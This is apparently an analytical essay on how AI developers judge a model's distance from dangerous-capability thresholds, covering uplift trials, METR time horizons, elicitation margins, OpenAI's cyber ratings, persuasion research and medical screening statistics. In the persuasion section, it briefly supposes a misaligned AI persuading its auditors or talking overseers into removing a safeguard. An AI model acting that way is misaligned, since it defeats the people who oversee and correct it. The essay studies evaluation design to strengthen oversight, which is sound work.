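In the first three domains, success here means releasing the agent, whether or not it causes mass casualties. The estimates are the lower of the two expert panels' averages.

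Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Amazon then trained the model to resist the kinds of requests involved and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer met the criteria. They could make this comparison because they had set the criteria in advance.

The numbers are still open to dispute. The reliability criterion is much stricter for chemical weapons than for radiological ones because a larger share of past chemical plots led to a release. Many of those attacks may have been much simpler than the ones participants had to plan. The criterion also uses the absolute chance of success, so it doesn't show how much of that chance is due to the model.

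The definition of a material improvement could miss important changes when success is rare. If the model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9%, this ninefold increase would fall short of the required 10 percentage points. The researchers could still have found material uplift on another measure, such as the accuracy of the plan.

Other developers can't apply the result directly, because their thresholds differ. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but the chemical domain of Amazon's trial excluded anyone with a chemistry degree. Meta's framework compares a model with textbooks, the internet and existing AI, while the trial's control group had only internet search. A new model would show less uplift if the control group could use older models.

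A developer can use criteria like these to see how far a model's measured effect is from the required one, but not to estimate how much more capable the model would have to be to close the gap, or how soon that might happen. The researchers also expect that they will have to recalibrate their scales and thresholds as models improve.

### Effective compute

Anthropic's old trigger for a full assessment was a 4x gain in effective compute since the last one. Anthropic could not have used that gain to estimate a model's distance from the threshold without also knowing how much effective compute would take a model over the threshold.

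Suppose a model scores 60 on a test, and each doubling of effective compute adds five points. The model would need 8 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold if it corresponds to a score of 75, but only twice as much if it corresponds to 65. Neither the wording of the weapons threshold nor the trials published so far show which score to use.

This helps explain why Anthropic could not establish the 6x buffer in the first version of its policy. Effective compute is still useful for deciding when to test again, because that requires only comparing two models.

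### Easier checkpoints and precursor skills

A developer doesn't need to locate a threshold exactly if it can find an easier task that any model over the threshold could do. For example, Anthropic's checkpoint for automated AI research consists of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. In an early version of this test, Anthropic used five tasks and set its warning level at 50%. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a task 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so it would probably reach the warning level. This rule is suitably cautious for a checkpoint, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can do the job reliably.

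A checkpoint is less useful once models pass it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take experts about 12 hours. A model that passes the checkpoint could be just below the research threshold or far below it, because research also requires judgement.

METR's recent tests suggest that this gap is still considerable. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate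 AI research and development. METR was uncertain about this, and based its view partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

Pistillo proposes a more detailed approach. Developers would replace their thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it becomes dangerous. Standards bodies would develop the list with industry, governments and academics. OpenAI's three automated tests for High cyber capability are a small example of this approach.

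If a skill on the list is necessary, a model that lacks it can't have crossed the threshold. This inference works best for thresholds about what a model can do alone. The weapons threshold concerns help given to people, who may supply a missing skill themselves or find another tool that has it. A developer also can't measure distance by counting the missing skills, because a model might gain the last one within weeks or not for years. And a model could have every skill on the list but be unable to combine them.

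### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put a model's capability on a scale with natural units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It estimates the rest.
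2. It runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

A developer can extrapolate on this scale because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the growth rate isn't constant. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

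METR has also struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) said in January that the latest models failed relatively few tasks even in its enlarged set. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR updated its tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

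The result also depends on which tasks testers choose. In early 2026, horizons based on another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they were growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. A horizon for software is weak evidence of how much a model could help a novice in a biology laboratory, so this method is mainly useful for assessing automated AI research and some kinds of cyberattack.

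Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. A developer that ignored this would overestimate how close a model was to replacing a researcher. But a model can sometimes do tasks much longer than its 50% horizon, which could be enough for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

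### A margin for better elicitation

All these measurements depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, so a developer has to leave a margin for what others might achieve later. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic included a margin in case someone improved a model through the company's fine-tuning service, or stole the model and improved it.

Few frameworks explain how to set this margin. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they described how they account for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven developers scored 10% or less.

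Anthropic has argued that a large distance from a threshold can make up for weak elicitation. After the company admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, critics questioned its claim that the risk was low. A researcher on its alignment stress-testing team replied that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over.

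This argument is reasonable if there is separate evidence that the model is far from the threshold. A model that fails a much easier task, even with good prompts and tools, would probably still be far from the threshold after some improvement. But if the only evidence comes from the tests with poor elicitation, the argument is circular, because better elicitation would also have reduced the measured distance.

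By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on its models being far from the thresholds. It said that in some cases they had "clearly approached" the thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It said this was partly because model evaluation was not developed enough to settle the question. It was also finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

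A developer could estimate the margin by testing a model twice, first with its usual methods and then with the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning that a specialist team could develop in a few weeks. If the second result were twice the first, the developer would have reason to allow for at least another doubling after release, when many more people will be trying to improve the model's results. The developer would need to repeat the comparison occasionally, because a new technique could add much more to one model than to another.

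### Expert forecasts

When no measure has a reliable trend, a developer has to ask people how close they think a model is to the threshold. Anthropic said it aimed to improve its informal forecasts of future test results until it could rely on them for risk judgements, which implies that it could not yet rely on them.

Forecasters can consider evidence that doesn't fit on any scale, such as a change in training methods, but their numbers deserve little trust without a track record. Forecasters of the mid-2025 laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices using models would succeed. That error was on the cautious side, but OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

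Anthropic could check its forecasts of test scores after every round and correct any consistent bias. Forecasts of whether a model has crossed a threshold would be much harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 models a 1% chance each, and none turns out to have crossed. This would happen 82% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 36% of the time if it were 5%. Twenty forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish a model at the decision point in the earlier example from one whose chance of having crossed is five times as high.

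### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a hypothetical developer decides that a model will reach the threshold for automated AI research when it can complete 16-hour tasks half the time. Suppose also that its current model has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, with an interval of 2 to 9 hours, and that horizons double every four months.

The time left is D × log₂(T/H), where T is the horizon at the threshold, H is the current horizon and D is the doubling time. Here T/H is 4, which is two doublings, so models would reach the threshold in eight months. The table shows how this estimate changes if one or more of the assumptions are wrong.

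| Assumption | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 4 hours | 2 | 8 months |
| Horizon of 2 hours | 3 | 12 months |
| Horizon of 9 hours | 0.83 | About 3 months |
| Better elicitation doubles the 4-hour horizon to 8 | 1 | 4 months |
| Horizons double every two months | 2 | 4 months |
| Horizon of 9 hours, and better elicitation doubles it to 18 | None | Already past 16 hours |

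Measurement error alone gives a range of about 3 to 12 months. Better elicitation halves the central estimate, and if the true horizon is at the top of the interval, better elicitation would immediately put the current model past the threshold.

Doubling or halving T or H changes the estimated time to the threshold by four months. If the real threshold corresponds to 8-hour tasks instead of 16-hour ones, the estimate is halved. A different set of tasks that gave horizons four times as long, as WeirdML did, would put the model at the threshold today unless the developer also changed the 16-hour figure. Testing on more tasks can reduce the measurement error, but it can't establish whether 16 hours is the right threshold.

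### When an estimate is good enough to skip testing

A developer can reasonably skip an intensive assessment if the model would still be short of the threshold at the next test, after cautious allowances for measurement error, better elicitation and further progress. If the next test in the example is six months away, the developer should do the assessment now, because the cautious estimates are under six months, even though the central estimate is eight.

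How cautious the allowances should be depends on the decision point. If the 2-to-9-hour range is a 95% interval, there is a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is above 9 hours, which is too high if the decision point is 1%. If the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the developer would need to assume a horizon of about 10.5 hours, or 2.6 times the central estimate, to reduce the chance that the true horizon is longer to 1%.

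It would then multiply this by 2 for better elicitation and by 2.8 for six months of progress, for a total allowance of nearly 15 times. A model would need a measured horizon of about one hour or less to be clearly far from the 16-hour threshold. If the developer repeated this measurement every two months, the allowance for progress would fall to 1.4 times, and a horizon of about two hours would be short enough. These figures treat the doubling time and the 16-hour threshold as known, so a developer that was unsure of either should use a larger allowance.

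The cheap test must also include tasks that the model still fails despite good elicitation. If the model passes nearly every task, as happened with METR's hardest tasks in June 2026, the developer has only a lower bound on its ability and can't use the test to show that it is far from the threshold. The tasks it fails should also be ones that any dangerous model could do. For the weapons threshold, developers have no agreed task of this kind and no trend they can extrapolate to the threshold.

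In biology, a developer may do better to compare a new model with one it has already assessed intensively than to estimate the new model's distance from the threshold. It would skip an assessment only if the new model did no better than the earlier one, much as the EU's Code of Practice allows. This won't work for a model more capable than any the developer has fully assessed. Each new frontier model would therefore still need an intensive assessment, unless the developer already has the safeguards in place and would keep them whatever the result.

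## Whether a judgement that a domain is far from its threshold stays true

A test result describes one model and stays true unless someone finds a better way to draw out that model's abilities. A judgement that a domain is far from its threshold also covers models the developer hasn't built yet, so any new model can make it wrong. Developers have published enough dated statements to check how long some of these judgements lasted.

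### OpenAI's ratings for cyberattack

The best record of whether such a judgement stays true is OpenAI's on cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough" to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It didn't expect this to remain true for long, because it was "on the cusp" of systems that could pose such risks. The percentages in the table are scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

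| Date | Model | Score or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | All models so far | Not yet capable of severe cyber harm |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76%; below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High; below Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
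| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

The April 2025 statement held for just under ten months in cybersecurity, until OpenAI first treated a model as High in that domain. In biology it held for only three months, until OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

Later judgements held for less time. In December 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High but expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and the next Codex model crossed it within ten weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the GPT-5.6 family below Critical. OpenAI announced 29 days later that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, after evaluations it had run "over the past few days".

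These intervals are short compared with the schedules in developers' frameworks. Suppose a developer with the same models had tested intensively for cyberattack capability in mid-April 2025 and every six months afterwards, testing only models it had already released. It would have tested GPT-5.3-Codex ten weeks after release and Astra six weeks after. Testing every three months would not have caught either model sooner, because none of the extra rounds would have fallen between either model's release and the next six-monthly round. OpenAI noticed both changes before release because it tests each new frontier model.

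### How exact the dates are

The date of a rating is when OpenAI changed its judgement, which may not be when a model crossed the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, however, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* similarly describes High as "a conservative deployment posture". A model may therefore have crossed the threshold later than February.

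The change would have looked much slower from outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse at cyberattack, although its capture-the-flag score on OpenAI's own tests was almost three times GPT-5's. It solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular had not made full use of compaction, a technique that lets a model continue a task after filling its context window (the amount of text it can work with at once). OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows and gave this as a main reason for the higher scores.

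In February, GPT-5.3-Codex again did no better than an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on Irregular's three groups of challenges. A developer relying only on these tests would have had little reason to revise its judgement in either month.

Scores on OpenAI's own tests did not rise steadily either. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges. The clearest change was on 15 simulated network attacks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed nine, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.3-Codex twelve, so results on this test declined slightly shortly before the jump.

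### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold in May 2025, so it could not have misjudged its distance from one. It listed cyber operations as a capability needing "ongoing assessment". It thought the right threshold and safeguards were unclear, partly because defenders can use the same skills. It promised specialised tests, which it could run before or after deployment, and hoped to publish updates about every six months.

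Eleven months later, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that, within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equal, but the estimate of at least six months looks badly wrong. Such estimates matter for testing because a developer may decide how urgently to examine a domain based partly on what it thinks its competitors can do.

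### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 mainly because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, not because it thought its models were poor persuaders. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. Anthropic left persuasion out of its May 2025 policy because it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

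The evidence on persuasion has since become much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

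| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had strong advantages. Four of them were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

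The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The lead may therefore be smaller in speech, where a listener can take in only a limited number of words a minute.

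In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

None of these results meets OpenAI's severity test. The experiments measured opinions and donations, and none showed how effects on these could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Fraud is perhaps the most direct way to cause losses that large, but scammers who took an average of $2,000 from each victim would have to cheat 100 million people to take $200 billion. Persuaders also have to get people's attention first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large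 Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and an experiment that puts every participant in a conversation mostly measures acceptance.

Persuasion could still contribute to severe harm in another domain. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI could try to persuade the people who audit it. OpenAI already includes successful social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) in its research category for long-range autonomy, though it doesn't set a threshold there. The new evidence is a good reason to test that narrower skill, even if OpenAI's criteria justified excluding political persuasion. Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out has weakened, since researchers can now measure the capability fairly well.

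### Domains that stayed below their thresholds

Some judgements lasted longer. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three tracked categories, and in April 2025 it thought its models were below all six. By September 2026 they had reached three, counting the precautionary ratings, but not Critical in biology or either threshold for AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI still treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High rather than Critical in biology and placed them below High in self-improvement, so its judgements about these three thresholds had lasted about 16 months.

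AI self-improvement is the better counter-example. OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to be as useful to each of its researchers as a capable mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack, was about as good as its predecessors at reproducing engineers' changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing research problems. So the two domains moved separately, although both depend on programming. But a model can be below a threshold and still close to it, and Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its own threshold for automated AI research.

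In November 2025, METR made a six-month forecast about this domain. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and thought OpenAI's further development was unlikely to reach 20 hours in that period. It also thought that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for a model to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. By May 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure horizons that long, so it would have struggled to tell whether a new model had passed 20 hours. Even if one had, METR's conclusion could still have held because of its claim about the speedup.

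Nuclear weapons may be another domain that has stayed far from its threshold. OpenAI stopped tracking them in April 2025, and Amazon's 2026 trial found no material uplift in that domain, though it tested only one model. The main obstacles are classified knowledge and scarce material, which better software does little to remove. A judgement of "far" probably lasts longer when the obstacles are of this kind, but there are too few cases to establish a rule.

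### Why these judgements go out of date

OpenAI's cyber scores rose so quickly partly because of a change in training: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model trained to work across several context windows. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the "forcing function" was the ability to work for long periods. Many attacks require trying one approach after another, so a model that loses track after an hour will fail even if it has every individual skill. Training a model to work for longer can therefore turn several partial skills into a complete one.

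Progress in coding also makes models better at cyberattacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research and medicine, among others, and described it as a coding model. A developer can therefore bring a model closer to a cyber threshold without intending to. Such gains do not spread evenly to other domains, since GPT-5.3-Codex's self-improvement results were flat.

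Models also improve when they have more computing power or use it more efficiently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 models did much better on a set of hacking tasks when they used more reasoning effort. On another test, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

Efficiency matters because it lets an attacker make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs a third as much, the same budget pays for thirty, and the chance rises to 45% even though the model is no better at the task.

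### When a judgement should expire

The simplest rule is to set a date for the next test. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has retested on time, but the developer has to choose the interval. OpenAI's six thresholds provide a rough base rate. There were three crossings in about 77 months, counting the time each threshold remained uncrossed and adding the six together, or about 4% a month. At that rate, the chance of a crossing would pass the 1% decision point from the earlier example about eight days after a perfectly reliable negative test.

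With only three crossings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 11% a month. Even at 0.8%, a developer could wait only about five weeks between tests. OpenAI chose to track these domains because it expected danger from them, so the rate is probably too high for a domain that is far from its threshold. But to go six months without retesting, a developer would need good evidence that the monthly chance of a crossing was below about 0.17%, less than a twentieth of the average for OpenAI's thresholds.

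A second approach is to retest after a given change in general capability, as Anthropic did with its 4x rule. This accounts for the speed of progress, but it can miss a jump in one domain. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose by only a fifth, from 2 hours 15 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, while the capture-the-flag score rose from 27% to 76%. A developer that retested only when the horizon doubled would not have run a new cyber assessment. METR's margins of error were wide, and it may not have made full use of compaction, but the developer would have faced the same problems.

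Developers could also stop assuming that a domain is far from its threshold when a related domain produces a surprising result. Before testing a model, staff would predict its scores in coding, cyberattack and AI research, and an unexpectedly high score in any of them would trigger new tests in all three. The jump in cyber scores in November 2025 would probably have triggered these tests. The developer has to define "unexpectedly high" in advance, because staff can explain away almost any result afterwards. If it sets each cutoff so that it expects only 1% of scores to exceed it, ten independent tests would produce a false alarm for about one model in ten, which is manageable.

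This rule works only if the developer runs the cheap tests and they are still difficult enough to show a jump. It would also miss a change that affects only a domain nobody tests. The rules therefore work best together, with the judgement expiring at a new frontier model, a surprise in a related domain, or a fixed date, whichever comes first. Renewing the judgement wouldn't always require an uplift trial. For a domain with a physical obstacle, a cheap test and a short check that the obstacle still exists might be enough.

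When a developer excludes a domain for a reason other than its distance from the threshold, it should review the decision if that reason changes. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", but sets no date. For persuasion, it could say in advance what evidence would make it reconsider, such as large losses from AI-run fraud or a model that reliably talks its human overseers into removing a safeguard.

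## What two-stage screening in medicine and statistics shows

Doctors have used two-stage testing on whole populations for decades and have kept far better records of the results than AI developers have. Everyone takes a cheap test, and only people with a worrying result go on to an expensive one. When a disease is rare, this avoids most of the expense, but a sick person whose cheap test comes back negative does not get the second test.

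### Bowel cancer screening

Every two years, the National Health Service (NHS) in England posts a test kit to people aged 50 to 74, who return a stool sample. A laboratory measures the blood in it, because bowel cancers and the polyps that can turn into them often bleed. If the amount is above a cut-off, the NHS offers a colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps.

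England is lowering its cut-off for bowel cancer screening from 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool to 80. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) estimates that this will raise referrals from about 2 in 100 participants to 3 in 100 and find about 600 more cancers early each year.

Researchers can find out which cases each cut-off misses by giving everyone the expensive test. Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, used data on 7,398 people in Germany who all had a colonoscopy regardless of their stool test result. Fifty-four had cancer. In the table, specificity is the share of people without cancer or an advanced precancerous growth who tested negative on the stool test.

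| Cut-off (µg/g) | People over the cut-off | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity | Extra colonoscopies per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.6% | 55.6% | 98.9% | — |
| 80 | 3.7% | 75.9% | 98.3% | About 7 |
| 20 | 8.8% | 88.9% | 94.3% | About 54 |
| 8.5 | 17.6% | 98.1% | 86.3% | About 130 |

Each step down the table requires more colonoscopies per cancer found, although the extra ones also find precancerous growths. The figures are imprecise because there were few cancers. At a cut-off of 120, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 41% to 69%.

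The cut-off a country chooses depends heavily on how many colonoscopies it can do. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports that the committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018. England will not finish introducing it until March 2028, partly because screening centres have to recruit staff. AI developers are also short of experts, so they too could set a high trigger. That may be unavoidable, but a developer should then say how many dangerous models it expects to miss, as health services can do for missed cases using the German data.

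Screening tests miss some cancers for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. Gerrard, Garau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers*, followed people in one Scottish region, where the cut-off is 80. Doctors diagnosed 546 cancers within two years of a screening test, and the test had flagged 289 of them (53%). Some of the other 257 may have started to bleed only after the test. Of those 257, 121 had scores between 10 and 79, so a lower cut-off could have caught them. The other 136 had scores below 10.

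In Flanders, where the cut-off is already 15, 83% to 92% of the missed cancers had scores of 10 or less, according to *Optimizing the colorectal cancer screening programme using faecal immunochemical test (FIT)*. An annual test would probably have missed most of them too. Similarly, if an automated AI test doesn't measure a dangerous skill at all, lowering its cut-off or running it more often will help little.

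### Why the first test should miss little

Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and make independent errors. A two-stage scheme identifies a true case only if both tests are positive, so its sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A false alarm also requires both tests to be positive, which happens for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of non-cases, so specificity rises to 0.99.

The second test can correct the first test's false alarms but not its misses, because only cases the first test flags get the second test. The first test should therefore have a low cut-off, allowing as many false alarms as the second stage can handle.

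If the errors are correlated, the combined sensitivity is Se₁Se₂ + ρ√[Se₁(1 − Se₁)Se₂(1 − Se₂)], where ρ is the correlation between the two results among true cases. With both sensitivities at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, or 0.855 if ρ is 0.5. The scheme misses fewer cases than it would with independent errors because the two tests tend to miss the same ones. If false alarms overlap to the same degree, the specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.945.

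The more two screens' misses overlap, the less a developer gains by using both and assessing any model that fails either one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives an example from Oxford, where patients with symptoms took the stool test twice. The first test flagged nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, flagging anyone with at least one positive result would have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer, so the sensitivity stayed at 90%, while 48 more people without cancer got a positive result. Ten cancers are too few to measure the overlap well, but the example shows why a second screen should work differently from the first.

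### An example with 200 cases

The five developers from the earlier staffing estimate, each with four models a year and ten risk domains, would have 200 pairs of a model and a domain a year. Suppose 10 of these pairs are truly over a capability threshold, and the screen has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags | 8 | 19 | 27 |
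| Screen clears | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The developers run 27 intensive assessments instead of 200 and miss two dangerous cases. If a lower cut-off raised the sensitivity to 0.9 and reduced the specificity to 0.8, the screen would flag 47 cases and miss one dangerous case. At 50 person-days per assessment, as assumed earlier, the 20 extra assessments needed to find one more dangerous case would take 1,000 person-days, or about four and a half person-years. That is a lot of work, but not obviously too much to detect a capability that could kill thousands of people.

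If the developers examine only the 27 flagged cases, and intensive assessments are always right, they will find eight dangerous cases. The screen will appear to have a sensitivity of 8/8, or 100%, even though it missed a fifth of the dangerous cases.

Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when the decision to check a patient depends on the result of the test under study or on other signs of disease (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). The bias also makes the specificity look far too low, in this case zero, because every safe case the developers examined was a false alarm. They can still correctly calculate the share of alarms that are real, which is 8 of 27, or 30%.

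The published comparisons of AI tests are open to the same bias, since most of them concern models with high scores.

### The correction of Begg and Greenes

Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to correct for verification bias if someone has also checked some of the cleared cases:

1. Calculate the share of true cases among the flagged cases checked (p₁) and among the cleared cases checked (p₀).
2. Apply these shares to all N₁ flagged cases and all N₀ cleared cases, including the unchecked ones.
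3. Calculate the corrected sensitivity as N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀).

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have the disease. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 58%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy gives about 67 true cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%.

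The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, chance alone determines who gets checked. A developer would break this assumption if it assessed a cleared model because staff were worried about that model. Such models are more likely to be dangerous than other cleared models, so the correction would overestimate the number of misses. If the developer instead chose old or small models for convenience, the correction would probably underestimate the number of misses.

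The simplest solution is to choose the cleared cases at random. If that is impossible, the developer should record why it chose each case. De Groot and colleagues recommend statistical methods that use these records to estimate the missing results, but no method can account for unrecorded reasons. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction that handles several screening tests at once, which would suit developers that run a set of automated tests on every model.

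### What it costs to find a miss

In the 200-case example, suppose the developers randomly choose 20 of the 173 cleared cases for an intensive assessment. The probability that they choose neither of the two dangerous ones is (153/173) × (152/172), or about 78%. The 20 assessments would take 1,000 person-days and have only about a 22% chance of finding at least one dangerous case.

With so few checks, the correction can't produce a figure close to the true sensitivity of 80%. If the developers find no misses, the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, p₀ is 1/20, which implies 8.65 dangerous cases among the 173, and the corrected sensitivity is 48%. If they find both, it is 32%.

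Finding no misses would also prove little. Even if the screen had missed 22 dangerous cases, a random sample of 20 would have a 5.5% chance of containing none of them. With 22 misses and 8 correct alarms, the screen would have caught only 8 of 30 dangerous cases, a sensitivity of 27%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical research. The problem is worse when the screen is good, because there are fewer misses to count. In their example, the corrected sensitivity would be 87% if the biopsies had found one missed case instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. They also examined a published study of a human papillomavirus test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. That figure would have been 70% if just one participant with a negative result had turned out to have the disease.

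The developers would need to check 96 of the cleared cases to have an 80% chance of finding at least one of the two misses. That would take 4,800 person-days, or about 22 person-years. If they instead checked 20 cases a year, and each year were like the first, they would have about a 71% chance of finding a miss within five years, but the models and the screen would have changed by then.

### Two-phase sampling

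A developer can learn more from a limited number of checks by planning them as a two-phase sample, a design that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1938. In the first phase, everyone takes a cheap test. In the second, researchers give an expensive test to random samples of the people the first test flagged and the people it cleared, usually sampling a larger share of those flagged. They then weight each result by the number of people it represents.

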